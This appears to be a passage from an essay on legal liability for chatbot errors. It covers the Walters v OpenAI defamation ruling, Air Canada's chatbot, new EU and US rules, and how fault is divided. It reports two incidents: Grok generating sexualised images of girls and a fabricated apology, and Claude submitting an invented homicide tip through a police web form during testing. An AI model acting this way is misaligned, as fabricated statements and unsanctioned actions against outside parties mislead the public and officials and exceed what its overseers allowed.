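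Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) identifies three independent grounds for the ruling. First, Cason decided that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses" and had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings. According to AEI, ChatGPT had also warned that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit and had no information from the period when the foundation filed it. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false and, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), admitted that he had not believed it.

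Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a model known to make things up. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took" (ruling quoted in Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). That would be strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness, but Walters had sued for negligence. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent such errors industry-leading. As a public figure, Walters also had to show "actual malice", which roughly means knowing that a statement is false or not caring whether it is, and he did not.

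Finally, Walters conceded that the false answer had caused no actual damages.

Each ground was enough to defeat the claim, so the case is weak evidence of how much protection a warning gives. Goldman thinks lawsuits of this kind have no future if disclaimers alone are enough, but that such a poor case offers limited guidance. Tedone expects the defence to weaken as chatbots improve, because people will trust them more, making it harder to assume that a reasonable user disbelieves their answers.

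OpenAI's warnings went to Riehl, but the false accusation was about Walters, who had not agreed to any terms. Letting those warnings protect OpenAI makes sense in defamation law, because a statement nobody believes can hardly damage a reputation. It would make much less sense if Riehl had believed the answer and published it. Walters could then have sued Riehl for repeating the accusation, and OpenAI would presumably have cited its warnings to argue that Riehl alone was to blame.

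Moffatt had no comparable reason for doubt. An airline is also the best authority on its own fares, whereas OpenAI is not an authority on a gun-rights lawsuit. A library that offers a chatbot for finding references is more like the airline in this respect.

A general warning also can't help Alice decide which references to look up. If one in ten is false, the warning appears beside the nine genuine ones as well, and she may well learn to ignore it. ChatGPT's message that it could not open the link was much more useful because it concerned the task at hand, although ChatGPT then generated a summary anyway. A disclaimer gives users more responsibility for checking answers without helping them do it, so it is a fairer defence when the answer is easy to check.

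### An apology that nobody at the company made

On 28 December 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, generated a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. News organisations then reported that Grok had apologised. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) traced the apology to another user, who had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The resulting note blamed "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Grok also generated a text that ended with "Deal with it" when a user asked for "a defiant non-apology".

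xAI had made no statement of its own for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). When Reuters asked the company for comment, it got the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies", as *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* recounts. Yet the Reuters headline began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images". Reuters later changed it and added more reporting.

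Experiments on apologies don't usually measure the harm this sort of apology can do. This one included a claim, which nobody at xAI had made, about what the company was doing. Readers could easily have concluded that xAI had admitted fault and was fixing the problem.

X's safety team finally responded on 3 January. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the team did not apologize for how Grok worked. Although Grok had generated text accepting blame on X's behalf, the team blamed users for their prompts and reminded them that they risked suspension and legal consequences.

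Users who ask for such images deserve a lot of blame because they act intentionally, whereas Alice asked for a real article. But that doesn't excuse a company for offering a system that does what they ask. According to a Futurism timeline, X Safety announced technical measures to restrict Grok on 14 January. The announcement suggests that the company had some ability to prevent the images all along. The next day Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over deepfakes Grok had generated of her. xAI countersued, alleging that she had broken the platform's terms of service. Someone who says a chatbot harmed her may therefore have to defend her own conduct as a user.

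A company can be responsible for its chatbot's statement even if the statement doesn't reliably reflect what the company thinks. It is therefore consistent to hold Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's words while denying that Grok's apology was xAI's. Air Canada lost because its chatbot was wrong about the airline's policy and a customer relied on it. If someone had relied on Grok's claim that xAI was reviewing its safeguards and was harmed as a result, that person could make a similar argument against xAI.

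### A false tip with no user to blame

In July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model used the form to submit a made-up tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip included a supposed recollection of "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description of the killer. Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but they didn't forbid submitting forms.

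The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they demanded that "technology companies" take all appropriate steps to keep false information from the police. Officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

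Nobody had asked the model for a tip, so the police had no user to blame. Anthropic had both trained the model and run the test, and it could have prevented the tip by forbidding the model to use forms. The case is therefore unusually simple, and a poor guide to what would happen if a customer's AI agent did the same thing, because the customer, the developer and the seller could each blame the others.

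*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one type of failure as "Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The wording puts the fault on the model, but Anthropic didn't use it to disclaim responsibility. The company informed the agencies concerned, changed its training and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It described the impact of the incidents it had found as minimal, while the police stressed that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Both descriptions are fair, since the tip did no known harm to the investigation, but it was a spam filter that stopped it.

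The police learned of the tip only because Anthropic told them. A company that had never examined its test records would have avoided the criticism, at least for a while. This is a reason to judge developers by how hard they look for errors as well as by how many they announce. Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame a developer for testing too little only because the story included that detail.

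### What new rules cover

Judges decided the lawsuits against Air Canada and OpenAI under general law on misrepresentation and defamation, which is much older than chatbots. Legislators have since written rules specifically for software or AI:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect | Could it help with the cost of Alice's mindfulness course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's revised Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 | Makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harms from defective products, including software | No, because the loss is purely financial |
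| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously | Only by removing one defence |
| Colorado's rule on relative fault | Part of a law passed in 2026 | Divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases | No |
| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not law | Would make developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Probably not |

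The European directive comes closest to what Walters wanted. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Nguyen and colleagues note that no American jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI products.

The directive lets people claim only for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used only for work are excluded, and purely financial loss does not count by itself. The directive therefore wouldn't have helped Moffatt, who overpaid for flights, or Walters, who complained of damage to his reputation. Alice's employer would be excluded anyway, because only individuals can claim.

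A claim may fail even when bad advice injures someone, because the directive counts software as a product but not information. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot's wrong dosage is comparable to the newspaper's advice or is a fault in the software that generated it.

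A company that puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the maker can count as the manufacturer. A business that sells another company's model as its own assistant "Maya" could therefore be liable as its manufacturer. Warnings give less protection under the directive than they may have given OpenAI in Georgia. A warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, although a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

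Under California's AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. This rules out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and other people's fault. A developer could therefore still blame the user, or argue that nobody could have predicted what its model did, which is close to Matthias's reason for thinking that learning machines leave a responsibility gap.

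Colorado's rule is more limited. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as part of the 2026 law that replaced the state's AI Act. It applies to lawsuits under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that automated technology materially influenced, and it assigns developers and deployers their respective shares of fault. If an employer used a biased screening tool to reject an applicant, a court would have to compare the developer's conduct with the employer's.

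The SAFE AI Act is the least certain of the four. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Its liability rule seems to fit the Philadelphia tip quite well, since the model did something unintended to an outside party, but it fits a false reference poorly, because Alice asked for an answer and decided what to do with it.

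### Where public blame and the law differ

The public mostly blames companies when a chatbot gives inaccurate information, but the strictest of these rules doesn't cover the most common result, wasted time or money. People with such losses usually have to rely on contract or negligence law. Under negligence law they must prove carelessness, which is expensive when the evidence is in a developer's files.

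People also distinguish between who is to blame and who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more. The respondents may have been thinking of who could afford it. In research by Hans, however, jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, rather than simply making them pay because they were rich. The jurors were also more suspicious of the injured individuals. A claimant like Moffatt might therefore benefit from the higher standard but still be asked why they hadn't clicked the link.

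Another difference is that people can blame the machine itself, while a court can't. AB 316 bars a company from blaming the machine in court, but it can't stop a juror from privately excusing the company or people from shifting some of the blame to the user.

### Arguments for making the user, developer or deployer responsible

The best argument for making users responsible is that they know what they will do with an answer. Nobody at the library or the developer knew that Alice's manager would spend money based on one reference, which Alice could have checked in a minute. If users never bore any of the losses, they would have less reason to check. The argument is strongest for professionals such as lawyers, whose clients pay them partly to be careful.

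The case for holding users responsible is weaker for everyone else. If the library's chatbot gives 200 false references a month, and one reference in ten is false, users would have to look up all 2,000 references to find the false ones. Software could check the same references against the catalogue at little cost. Holding users responsible whenever a warning was on the screen would also make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The person harmed may also not be a user, as in Walters's case.

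Developers, by contrast, can reduce errors for everybody at once, because only they can retrain the model. They also know the most about how often it fails. Nguyen and colleagues cite Justice Roger Traynor's argument in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. Traynor reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among all its customers, whereas a single injured person may be unable to bear it. Goldman's reading of the Walters case adds a reason to prefer strict liability to negligence. If courts measure care by industry standards, a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets its own standard.

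Cason objected that under strict liability a company could not run a language model without being liable for its mistakes. That's true, but it need not stop a company from running one, since bottle makers have stayed in business under strict liability for decades. Text is harder to insure than bottles, though, because a chatbot makes far more errors than a bottling plant, most of them harmless, and the cost of each depends on what a stranger does with it. Developers might respond by training models to decline more questions, which would deprive users of many correct answers. A developer also can't control whether a deployer connects the model to a catalogue, tests it or hides the warnings.

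The case for making deployers responsible starts from that control. The deployer chooses the task, the audience and the safeguards, and deals with the customer. Nguyen and colleagues compare an AI to an employee. An employer is generally liable for harm its employees do at work, even if it was not careless itself. If companies had to answer for AI in the same way, they could not escape liability by replacing a clerk with a chatbot, and would have one less reason to do so. A deployer that thought the model was at fault could recover the money from the developer under their contract.

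That last step works better for some deployers than for others. When Microsoft built a chatbot on GPT-4, it could negotiate with OpenAI over who pays for errors. A university library will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms, and may close the service if it cannot bear the risk. The comparison with employees is also imperfect, because an employer can ask an employee about a mistake and get an answer based on memory. But the library chose to put the chatbot in front of the public, and Alice had no say in the library's contract with the developer.

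The choice of comparison can change how much each person pays. Under the employee comparison, the deployer takes on the AI's whole share of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% was over the 60% threshold above which a defendant may have to pay the whole award.

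A court could instead compare the AI to a wrongdoer who has gone bankrupt. American courts usually divide a bankrupt party's share of the damages among the other parties in proportion to their fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, the remaining parties' shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, an injured driver who was partly at fault had to absorb two thirds of the missing share.

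Suppose a jury thought the library's chatbot was 50% at fault for the wasted money, the library 30% and Alice 20%. If the court treated the chatbot as an employee, the library's share would rise to 80% and Alice's would stay the same. If the court treated it as a bankrupt defendant, the library's share would rise to 60% and Alice's would double to 40%.
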